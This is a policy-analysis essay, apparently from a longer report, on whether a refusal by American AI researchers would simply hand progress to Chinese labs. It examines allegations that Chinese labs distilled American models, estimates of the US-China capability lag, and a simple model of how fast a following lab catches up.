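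But Chinese labs have automated researchers too. Kimi reports that, late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the small programs that control how a chip carries out its calculations. Better kernels get more work out of each chip, which is what a lab short of chips needs. AI may be especially good at this work because a computer can check a kernel's results and time how fast it runs. Automation could therefore offset some of the effect of the export controls, although American labs can use it in the same way.

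Automation also makes refusal less effective. If half the researchers on a project stop work, their employer can ask Claude to do more and have the remaining staff supervise it. The objection that someone else will do the work would still hold, but that would now be the refusers' own employer, using a model they had helped to build.

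## How much do Chinese models depend on the outputs of American ones?

Chinese labs can also make up for a shortage of chips by distilling American models. In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). If Chinese labs rely heavily on American teachers, a refusal that halted American progress would also hold back the Chinese labs that are supposed to carry on the work. American officials, American companies and the Chinese government disagree sharply about how much the labs rely on American models, and most have something to gain from their answer.

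### Learning from probabilities, answers or grades

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, then picks one. A developer who has the teacher's weights can read all those probabilities and train the student to match them. At each position in a text, the developer calculates a loss, which measures how far apart the two models are:

loss = the sum, over all tokens, of p × ln(p / q)

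Here p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. The loss is zero when p and q are equal for every token. Suppose the text so far is "The doctor picked up the". The teacher gives 60% to "phone", 30% to "chart" and 10% to "pen", while the student gives them 50%, 20% and 30%. The loss is 0.12. The training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss, which makes "phone" and "chart" more likely and "pen" less likely. It does the same at many other positions.

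A customer who pays for access normally sees only what the teacher writes. She might see "phone", and she could train the student to make that word more likely, with a loss of −ln(q) for "phone". She couldn't learn from that one answer that "chart" was a good alternative and "pen" a poor one. Written answers carry less information per token but are still useful. The developer gathers questions, records the teacher's answers, discards the bad ones and fine-tunes the student to reproduce the rest. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former member of OpenAI's board, described this to senators as a way to create training data (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

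The teacher can also grade the student's answers for reinforcement learning. This is most useful for tasks such as writing a report, where no program can check the result. The grader doesn't need to be much better than the student at the task itself, because judging a piece of work is often easier than producing it.

### Which kind DeepSeek's V4 paper describes

The specialists that DeepSeek distilled into V4 were all its own models, more than ten of them, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. The student writes an answer, and DeepSeek compares its probabilities with the specialists' at each token:

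loss = the sum, over all specialists, of w × D(student, specialist)

The weight w reflects how important each specialist is. D is the same kind of measure as before with the two models swapped, so it averages over the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's. In the doctor example, D would be 0.16, mainly because the student gives "pen" much too high a probability. The student also learns from its own mistakes, because it wrote the text.

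DeepSeek computes this loss over the whole vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which requires the specialists' weights. It doesn't have the weights of Claude or GPT, so it cannot copy them this way. American labs do much the same with their own models. Toner notes, for example, that Google distils its small Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models.

American outputs could still have entered V4 at an earlier stage. DeepSeek first fine-tuned each specialist on "high-quality, domain-specific data", but didn't identify the data's source in its description of that stage.

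### What the American companies and agencies allege

The most detailed public accusation is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). The company says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms. All three labs wanted Claude's skill at tasks that take many steps or use tools, and MiniMax and Moonshot also wanted its programming ability. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek.

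In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign of 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by the Washington think tank SCSP, puts the total for the four companies at more than 44.8 million. SCSP warns that these are a provider's allegations, which nobody has independently verified.

In a February memo to the House committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American labs (Taipei Times, 2026). In September it accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

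In a White House memo on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were distilling American models on an "industrial scale". He didn't name any companies (Defense One, 2026). He conceded that the resulting models may not fully match the originals but said they can look competitive on some benchmarks, according to Open Magazine's *White House Warns of Chinese 'Industrial-Scale' Campaigns to Steal US AI Capabilities*.

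The government went much further in September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies. They said distillation was "the core — not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, and had been going on since at least late 2024 (Caixin Global (2026)). The agencies also listed the American models they believed each company had copied. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But the list doesn't show how much distillation improved the Chinese models, which the agencies would need to show to justify the word "core".

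### What Chinese documents show

In November 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents. The review is some of the best evidence that distillation from American models is common in China, because much of it comes from Chinese researchers describing their own work. In a 2024 paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to fine-tune one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models (AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026)).

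These papers are weaker evidence about the models that matter most for refusal, because they describe attempts to improve small or existing models and don't show how Moonshot or DeepSeek trained their largest ones. Reuters also found that government documents encourage distillation to spread AI through Chinese industry, but don't specifically call for distilling American models.

### Who gains from each account

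Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, and Chinese competitors undercut them. In July 2026, a million tokens of output cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable and about $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, according to Fortune (2026). If Washington punished the Chinese labs for distillation, both American companies would probably win customers. Anthropic also supports export controls on chips, and argued in its February post that distillation strengthens the case for them.

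Other American companies have the opposite interest. In July the chief executive of Nvidia published a letter, also signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face (a website where developers share models), asking policymakers to avoid sweeping restrictions. Caixin Global reports that the signatories called distillation an essential technique. Nvidia wants as many companies as possible to train models, and Hugging Face relies on open models. Meta released its own open-weight model a few weeks later and drew attention to the use of distillation in its training.

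The accusations may still be true. Anthropic can see its own customers' traffic, and it gave a separate count for each lab, though a single alarming total would have served its purposes just as well. But Anthropic decides which exchanges count as distillation, and outsiders can't check those decisions.

### How much text is 16 million exchanges?

Anthropic did not say how long the exchanges were. If each came to between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would make 16 to 32 billion tokens. That is only about 0.1% to 0.2% as much text as the 14.8 trillion tokens of V3's pre-training. The same assumption gives these figures for each company:

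| Company | Claude exchanges, at least | Tokens | Compared with V3's pre-training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.15–0.3 billion | 0.001–0.002% |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 3.4–6.8 billion | 0.02–0.05% |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 13–26 billion | 0.09–0.18% |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 29–58 billion | 0.2–0.4% |

The assumed length is reasonable, since the September advisory's "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" also suggests an average in the thousands per exchange. Programming tasks can run much longer, but even at 10,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges would be only about 1% of V3's pre-training text.

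Distillation through a paid interface therefore can't replace pre-training. A lab that wanted 14.8 trillion tokens from a frontier model would need at least 7 billion exchanges of this length. It would pay about $740 million at Fable's price, compared with the roughly $5.6 million that DeepSeek reports for V3's final training run. It would also need the chips to train on all that text.

Post-training is different because it uses far less data. DeepSeek's V3 report describes a fine-tuning set of 1.5 million examples. MiniMax alone allegedly had more than eight times as many exchanges with Claude. The Shanghai team thought 10,750 examples were worth training on. A pre-trained model already has much knowledge and skill, and a few thousand good examples can teach it to use them, for instance by working through a problem in steps and checking the result.

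In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek compared two ways of training a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. It trained one copy with reinforcement learning and another on answers from R1. On a hard American mathematics competition, the first copy scored 47% and the second about 73%. The answers came from DeepSeek's own model and the model trained on them was fairly small, so we can't assume that Kimi K3 gained nearly as much from Claude. But the result shows that training on a strong model's answers can help a lab more than a lot of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek added that going beyond the current limits of AI might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

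The purchase price of distilled data is also a poor guide to its value. The September advisory criticizes DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for leaving out the cost of such data, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. But even at Fable's price, DeepSeek's 150,000 known exchanges with Claude would have cost no more than about $15,000. The main omission is the work Anthropic did to make Claude's answers worth copying.

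### The case for doubting that it matters much

Bahrad Sokhansanj argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) that nobody knows how much distillation contributes to the strongest Chinese models. It might advance them significantly or mostly help smaller models. His best example is DeepSeek, which had far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax but still makes some of China's most powerful models. He suggests that DeepSeek's use may have been closer to what every AI company does. Elon Musk admitted in court in 2026 that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies."

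The DeepSeek example is good evidence that the number of exchanges doesn't determine how good a model is, since MiniMax had about 87 times as many and did not build a clearly better model. The example is weaker evidence that DeepSeek gained little. Anthropic counted only the exchanges it detected on Claude, and the advisory also accuses DeepSeek of distilling GPT, Gemini and Grok. Even the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic detected are about 14 times as many examples as the Shanghai team used.

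Sokhansanj also objects to the word "theft", because a distiller never gets the model's weights and sees only the kind of answer that any customer could buy. He thinks copyright, patent and trade secret law all fit distillation badly, and that the clearest offence is getting access under false pretences. The legal question matters to lawyers and Congress, but it doesn't affect the question of refusal, because a Chinese lab gains as much from an answer whether or not it broke the law to get it.

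Several other experts think distillation helps but isn't the main cause of Chinese progress. Toner told the Senate that it "clearly provides a boost" but is unlikely to be the only or even the primary reason that Chinese companies keep up. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, which asks the government to act against the practice, accepts that training on another model's outputs doesn't always improve a model and may not help with reinforcement learning. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) makes a similar case from China, pointing out that a lab can't extract a new architecture, such as DeepSeek's sparse attention, from another model's answers. DeepSeek's published designs support this, but architecture mostly determines how much compute a model needs to train and run, so the argument doesn't settle how much the model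 learned from American ones.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also played a part.

The timing doesn't settle the matter either. By SCSP's rough reading of an Epoch AI index that combines more than 50 benchmarks, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158. Most of the narrowing therefore came before or near the start of the campaigns that the agencies describe, and the gap then widened while some of those campaigns were under way. This counts somewhat against the view that distillation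 is the core of the Chinese strategy, though labs may well have copied GPT-4 undetected in 2023 and 2024. SCSP says that benchmarks alone can't separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese engineering.

A lab could settle much of this by training two copies of the same large model, one with American outputs and one without, but nobody seems to have published such a test for a frontier model. For now, the most reasonable reading is that distillation saves Chinese labs a lot of work in post-training, especially on programming and multi-step tasks, but that they build the underlying models themselves.

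### How the accused have replied

None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed covered Anthropic's February accusations. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when it told Nature's reviewers of its R1 paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek accepted that the web pages it trained on would include text written by other companies' models. Every lab that trains on the recent web learns from its rivals in this way, even unintentionally.

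The Chinese government has been more outspoken. In July, responding to American claims about Kimi K3, the Ministry of Commerce flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that the practice was widespread in both countries (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). After the September advisory, it called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The papers that Reuters found make a blanket denial hard to believe, at least for universities and for Alibaba's smaller models.

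Outside researchers gave Moonshot some support in July, pointing out that the Americans had offered no evidence for the claims about K3 (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The advisory and OpenAI's accusation came later.

### Western companies that build on Chinese models

American companies also use Chinese models, usually openly, because the Chinese labs publish their weights. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It didn't mention this at launch, but admitted it after developers found the model's name in the software. According to Fudan University, a Cursor employee later said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Airbnb has used Qwen for customer service, and the chief executive of the cryptocurrency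 company Coinbase said it had halved its AI spending by moving more staff to Chinese models, as Fortune reports.

Some American use of Chinese models is distillation in the strict sense, which means training one model on another's outputs. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines Lab pre-trained its Inkling model itself, but used text generated by the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 to start its fine-tuning. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models, so a start-up that wants a strong teacher model may find it easier to use a Chinese one. In July 2026 Beijing in turn accused American firms of training on Chinese models' outputs (AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026)).

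Sequoia also cites a count in which Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Sequoia invests in AI companies and wants American labs to sell training rights to start-ups, so it has a reason to stress how much developers depend on Chinese models. But *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, also found that Qwen had over 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, more than any other model family.

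Refused work could therefore go ahead without Chinese labs doing all of it. If staff at American labs declined to build a model for some purpose, a start-up in San Francisco could adapt Kimi K3 for it, or a government contractor could adapt Qwen. The Chinese lab that supplied the base model wouldn't need to know about the project. This route is most plausible for applications that need a good model but not the best one. It depends on Chinese labs continuing to publish new models, and Sequoia cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced ones.

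### What a Western refusal would leave to copy

If the American labs stopped training stronger models but kept selling Claude, GPT and Gemini, Chinese labs could still try to learn from those models. The "research strikes" that DeepMind staff have discussed would leave Gemini available, because the strikers would keep making minor updates to it. Even if the companies withdrew their models from sale, Chinese labs would keep the answers they had already collected.

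A halt at the American frontier would, however, leave Chinese labs without stronger American models to learn from. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that each new generation of American models lets Chinese developers secure further gains, and Sequoia likewise says that every Western advance gives Chinese labs another teacher. Both were arguing for tighter defences, but if they are right, a halt would cut off those gains too. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, so it evidently thought the newer model was worth switching to. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by stronger providers.

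Chinese labs would lose the benefit of American outputs gradually. A Chinese model can learn a lot from American ones while it is well behind them, so with the hypothetical eight-month lag used earlier, the American models would remain useful for roughly eight months. After that, copying their answers would help it little, though it could still improve through reinforcement learning. A short refusal would therefore deprive Chinese labs of very little, while a refusal lasting years would take away one of their cheaper ways to improve.

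It also matters which employees refuse. American labs have teams that detect and block distillation. If those teams joined a walkout while the company kept selling its models, Chinese labs might find its existing models easier to copy. Researchers who want to slow AI everywhere would have a good reason to ask those teams to stay at work.

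## Would Chinese labs keep advancing if the American frontier stopped?

Chinese labs would almost certainly keep advancing if American labs stopped frontier work, because they would still have their own researchers, chips and methods. Their speed is much harder to predict, because nobody has seen them work without American labs ahead of them. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. The best evidence is how far behind Chinese labs are and how much they seem to gain from following American ones.

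### How far behind are Chinese models?

Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Estimates from 2026 fall on both sides of that average. In May, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this is a reasonable estimate of the Chinese lag, although it leaves out closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives the same figure, from a report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

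The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, found a longer lag. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested by then, about eight months behind the frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber skills, such as exploiting software flaws. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that AISI found recent open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, a gap that had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

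The testing company Artificial Analysis ranks models but doesn't estimate the time lag between them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 placed third on its index in July 2026, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). American labs have since released stronger models. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put Chinese models' possible lag at up to nine months as Washington tightens its rules on chips and distillation.

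Seven months is therefore still a reasonable central estimate, and the true figure could easily be anywhere from four to nine.

### Why the estimates differ

How far DeepSeek's V4 trailed American models depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own published results showed that V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

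To get one number from many tests, CAISI borrowed a method that examiners use to compare students who have sat different papers. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

chance of solving the task = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI fitted ability (θ) and difficulty (δ) to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then compared V4's ability with the American trend.

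Two of the nine benchmarks that CAISI ran on V4 were not public, and V4 did much worse than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on both. V4 scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% on rewriting programs in another programming language, and 46% against 79% on a set of abstract puzzles. The gap was much smaller on public tests, with 90% against 96% on hard science questions and 97% against 100% on a mathematics competition. A developer may have trained its model on public questions or very similar ones, even by accident. gleech suggests that Chinese models may also do less well on tasks they haven't seen.

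Hidden tests don't explain the whole difference, though. V4 scored 32% against 71% on a set of security challenges that CAISI drew from a university's training platform. V4 may be weaker at difficult tasks like these, which take many steps. DeepSeek also chose which results to report, while CAISI committed to its tests before it saw any scores. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which also runs the export controls, so it isn't disinterested, but its method seems fair.

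Percentage gaps in scores make the lag look smaller than it is. Stanford's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was around 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. But V4 was eight months behind overall even though it was only six points behind on the science questions. When the best models score close to 100%, a test can't show how much better one of them is.

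Epoch AI's points are easier to convert into months. Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so Kimi K3's five-point deficit to Fable 5 in July comes to about four months. However, in early 2026 Epoch put the gap for open models at eight points and four months, which implies that the frontier was rising by about 24 points a year. At that rate, five points would be only two and a half months. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for Qwen3-Max is 140 to 153, which covers almost a year of progress at the slower rate.

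The measured lag also depends on timing, since it drops when a Chinese lab releases a strong model and then grows until the next one. Alibaba's Qwen3 reached 145 points in July 2025, a score that OpenAI had passed only in April. At the start of December, the best Chinese models were still at about 145, while Google had reached 154, and the lag had roughly doubled. Measurements of Kimi K3 from the week of its release also show the lag at a low point.

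All these estimates compare models that outsiders can test, but American and Chinese labs also have models that outsiders can't test. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. If the gap between unreleased and released models is larger at American labs than at Chinese ones, the true lag is longer than estimated.

The lag also depends on the skill. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites and apps. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was far behind at hacking. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, the best American models worked out how to take full control of the target in about 20 cases, while K3 did so in none. In a simulated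 attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results show what those models can do rather than what a customer could get from them.

Researchers would therefore leave Chinese labs with much more catching up to do by refusing to build hacking tools than by refusing to improve a website builder.

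### What a follower gains from a leader

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, December 2026) proposes asking what the gap would look like if American labs slowed down. It separates what Chinese models can do because of China's own chips, researchers and data from what they can do because of the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returnees, and the use of American models as research tools.

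Their second category covers more than a refusal would take away. If researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI stopped work, Nvidia would still make chips, smugglers would still move them, and spies could still steal the plans of existing models. A Chinese lab would lose only the benefits that depend on someone else being ahead.

One of these is proof that a goal is reachable. In September 2024 OpenAI released early versions of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI didn't publish the training method, but every other lab now knew that the approach worked. Four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, which scored 139 on Epoch's index against 137 for o1-mini, the smaller of OpenAI's early versions. A lab that knows an approach can work can put most of its chips into it instead of spreading them over several ideas, which matters most to a lab with few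 chips. After an American stop, Chinese labs would still have this advantage, but only up to the point the American labs had reached.

Chinese labs also benefit from published methods. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the basic design behind nearly all of today's language models. American labs now publish much less, so a stop would deprive Chinese labs of fewer papers than it would have a few years ago. Chinese labs would also gradually lose the benefit of distilling American models.

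Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says that Chinese labs also use American models to speed up their own research and development. If American companies stopped frontier work but kept selling access, these models would remain available but stop improving. Chinese labs could also use their own models for this work, as Moonshot did with an early version of K3.

Chinese labs have also developed important methods of their own. DeepSeek's methods include the compressed attention memory, group relative policy optimisation and sparse attention. Moonshot modified Muon, a training algorithm that Keller Jordan and others had published in 2024, to keep very large runs stable. It then trained Kimi K2 without any sudden jumps in the error.

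Most of these inventions make a known kind of model cheaper to train or run. They are weaker evidence that Chinese labs could find the next new kind of model, as OpenAI did with o1. But Chinese labs have had good reason to work on efficiency because they have few chips, and little reason to try unproven approaches while they could copy proven ones. They may therefore be more capable of exploring than their record suggests.

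### A simple model of following

An illustrative model shows how much this matters. Measure progress in months of advance at the old American pace, so that American labs move forward 12 months each year. Suppose that the speed of Chinese labs, as a fraction of that pace, is

a + b × gap,

where the gap is in years. Here a is the speed Chinese labs could manage with nobody ahead of them. The rest, b × gap, is what they gain from following, and it shrinks as they catch up because there is less left to copy.

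The lag has stayed at around seven months, so Chinese labs must have been advancing at about the same speed as American ones. That means a + b × 7/12 = 1. If a is 0.4, for example, b is about 1.03.

Now suppose all Western frontier work stops. The gap closes quickly at first and then more slowly, and Chinese labs reach the old frontier after

(1/b) × ln(1 + b × gap / a) years.

From then on they move at speed a. If a is 1, following has no benefit, b is zero, and they take seven months. The table gives the results for three values of a, along with two milder cases.

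| | a = 1 | a = 0.4 | a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the old frontier after a total stop | 7 months | 11 months | 14 months |
| Absorption share over two years | 71% | 22% | 8% |
| Lag at the end of a six-month total stop | 1 month | 2.3 months | 2.7 months |
| Lag if American labs slow by 30% for good | None: Chinese labs overtake after 23 months | Settles at 3.5 months | Settles at 4.4 months |

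The value of *a* matters much more than the exact lag. When *a* is 0.4, a four-month lag gives a two-year absorption share of 30%, and a nine-month lag gives 17%. With a seven-month lag, changing *a* from 0.4 to 1 raises the share from 22% to 71%. tilmanr and Schaeffer are right that most of the debate has been about the lag, which matters less.

The 30% slowdown is probably closer to what a real refusal could achieve. If a is 0.4, American labs would advance about 17 months over two years instead of 24. Chinese labs would have less to follow, so they would advance about 20 months instead of 24. The American lead would shrink, but the world's best model would still be American, so Chinese labs would have made up none of the lost progress.

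In this model, American labs stay ahead as long as their speed remains above a. If a is 0.4, researchers would have to cut American progress by 60% or more before Chinese labs caught up. If a is 1, Chinese labs would overtake American labs after any slowdown that lasted long enough.

### How fast could Chinese labs go alone?

Nobody has measured *a*, but the long-run stability of the lag suggests that it is below 1. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a year as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Labs with such different resources would be unlikely to progress at the same speed for three years if they were working independently. If the Chinese labs were following the American ones, that would explain the matching speeds.

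The scores since late 2025 also fit this explanation, because Chinese labs moved faster when they had further to catch up. Between November 2025 and July 2026, the best Chinese score rose by about 13 points, from 145 to the 158 of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The best American score rose by about nine, from 154 to Fable 5's 163. But this is only one episode, and K3 was much larger than its predecessors, so Moonshot may have gained more from the model's size than from following other labs.

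Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* suggests another explanation. He estimates that the United States has ten times as much compute as China, which gives it a lead of one to two years. If so, having fewer chips puts a country behind but doesn't necessarily slow its progress, as long as compute grows at the same rate in both countries. Chinese labs working alone might then take one to two years to reach the old frontier and continue at full speed afterwards. Their absorption share would be between 0% and 50% after two years, and between 50% and 75% after four. With *a* at 0.4, the simple model gives only 31% after four years.

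Chinese labs would be unlikely to keep advancing at full speed if the American frontier stopped. While the export controls hold, Chinese compute will probably grow more slowly than American compute, and Anthropic thinks the gap is widening. But the length of the stop would matter a lot, because Chinese chipmakers would have time to improve if it lasted many years.

China's large number of labs is a reason to expect a higher a. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. Many of the Chinese labs publish their weights and methods, so each could follow whichever was ahead. If the American frontier stopped, a Chinese lab would take over the lead, though with fewer chips.

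People who expected Chinese labs to stay far behind have also been wrong. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* collects their predictions, including one that China had neither the resources nor the interest to compete with the United States on artificial general intelligence. Anyone who relies on a very low value of a is making a similar prediction.

A value between 0.3 and 0.7 seems most plausible, though this is little better than a guess. That range would give a two-year absorption share of 15% to 46% after a total stop.

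### What the model leaves out

The model holds a constant, but a stop could raise or lower it. American customers might turn to Chinese companies for better models, and the extra revenue could pay for more chips. More researchers might return to China. But the November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad could slow Chinese labs just when they no longer had American labs to follow. Chinese companies and officials might also decide to slow down or speed up once nobody was ahead of them.

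AI's growing role in research is harder to allow for. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because models increasingly help to build their successors. If so, a seven-month American lead is now a larger gap in capability than it was in 2024. Chinese labs would take longer to close that gap at their old speed. But they would get more help from their own models as they approached the level at which the Americans stopped, so they might speed up.

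The strength of this effect is uncertain. In the podcast *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI says the most striking figure he has seen is that OpenAI researchers' spending on Codex, the company's programming agent, doubled every month. He takes this as some evidence that they find it valuable, but notes that some of the increase may come from researchers who previously used ChatGPT for the same work. He doesn't think the published measurements are strong evidence that AI progress is about to sustain itself.

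The model also treats the frontier as a single number. K3's results at web design and hacking suggest that Chinese labs would pass the old frontier in some skills within weeks of a stop and take well over a year in others. The Decoder thinks K3's weakness at hacking fits the allegations of distillation. If it's right, Chinese labs may have to develop their models' hacking skills largely by themselves, and they would be slower to take up hacking than the average suggests.

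### Would slowing down cost America its lead?

Amodei has given different answers to this question. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he said the argument that "China will just jump ahead and beat us" if America slowed itself down was "absolutely correct". By September 2026 he was proposing that AI companies in democratic countries slow down together. He thought even an extra year or two to work on safety would help a great deal, and a coordinated slowdown could provide that time without giving up the American lead. In November he still described stopping as "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

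These positions are compatible if slowing and stopping have very different effects, as they do in the simple model when a is well below 1. With a at 0.4, American labs could stay ahead indefinitely at 70% of their old speed, and after 40 months they would be a year behind their old schedule. But if a is 1, each month of delay shortens the lead by a month, so America could delay by only seven months before it lost the lead. Amodei's extra year or two would then require a longer initial lead or an agreement with China.

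Anthropic's 2028 paper describes American models as "at least several months ahead" and argues that the United States could extend this lead to between 12 and 24 months by stopping chip smuggling, closing off overseas data centres and blocking distillation. It predicts that the lead would build on itself, because more chips allow more experiments. The target looks achievable in the simple model. If a is 0.4 and these measures halve what Chinese labs gain from following, the lag grows to 14 months. America would then lose its lead about 21 months after a total stop, instead of 11.

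The same paper gives a reason to worry about slowing down before that happens. Anthropic thinks that a close race makes companies release models sooner and test them less, and makes governments reluctant to regulate. If a refusal cut the lag from seven months to three and a half, the researchers who stayed at work could therefore become less careful, even though America kept its lead. Whether that outweighs the benefit of slower progress depends on how much companies would react to a Chinese rival being a few months closer, given that they already compete with American rivals only weeks behind them.

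Alexander's essay is about safety laws, which slow a lab down much less than a strike would. He estimates that the rules under discussion in late 2025, such as publishing a safety policy and testing models for dangerous abilities, would add about 1% to the cost of training, and that the next round might add another 1%. Together, they would reduce America's compute advantage from tenfold to about 9.8 times. He equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, so America would lose three to six days.

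His method can also be used to roughly estimate the effect of a larger refusal. If strikes made American labs half as productive, as though they had lost half their compute, the lead would shrink by about 30%, or between four and seven months. The comparison is loose, because a strike removes skilled workers rather than chips, but it suggests that only a very large refusal would eliminate the advantage that chips provide. Alexander points out that selling advanced chips to China could do much more damage, by reducing the American advantage to about two to one. At the same conversion rate, that would shorten the lead by between eight and 17 months.

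Other critics doubt that the lead is worth so much. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds Amodei's account of the danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the leader must lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a slightly better model turns into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter, and how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

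Bauschard's questions matter for refusal because, in the formula, the moment when Chinese labs catch up is a turning point. It may well be one for someone like Leavy, who thinks reaching superintelligence first is one way to win. But catching up on an average of many benchmarks means much less to someone who worries about cyberattacks on power stations, because Chinese labs could do that with better mathematics and web design and still be unable to break into a well-defended network.

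## Would Chinese companies and the Chinese state want the refused work?

The estimates of how fast Chinese labs could advance alone assume that these labs would want to build what the American labs had been working toward. The Chinese state mostly wants AI in factories, hospitals and offices, which doesn't require the world's best model. Several Chinese companies want more than that, and they have said so more openly over the past year or so.

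### A policy of putting AI to use

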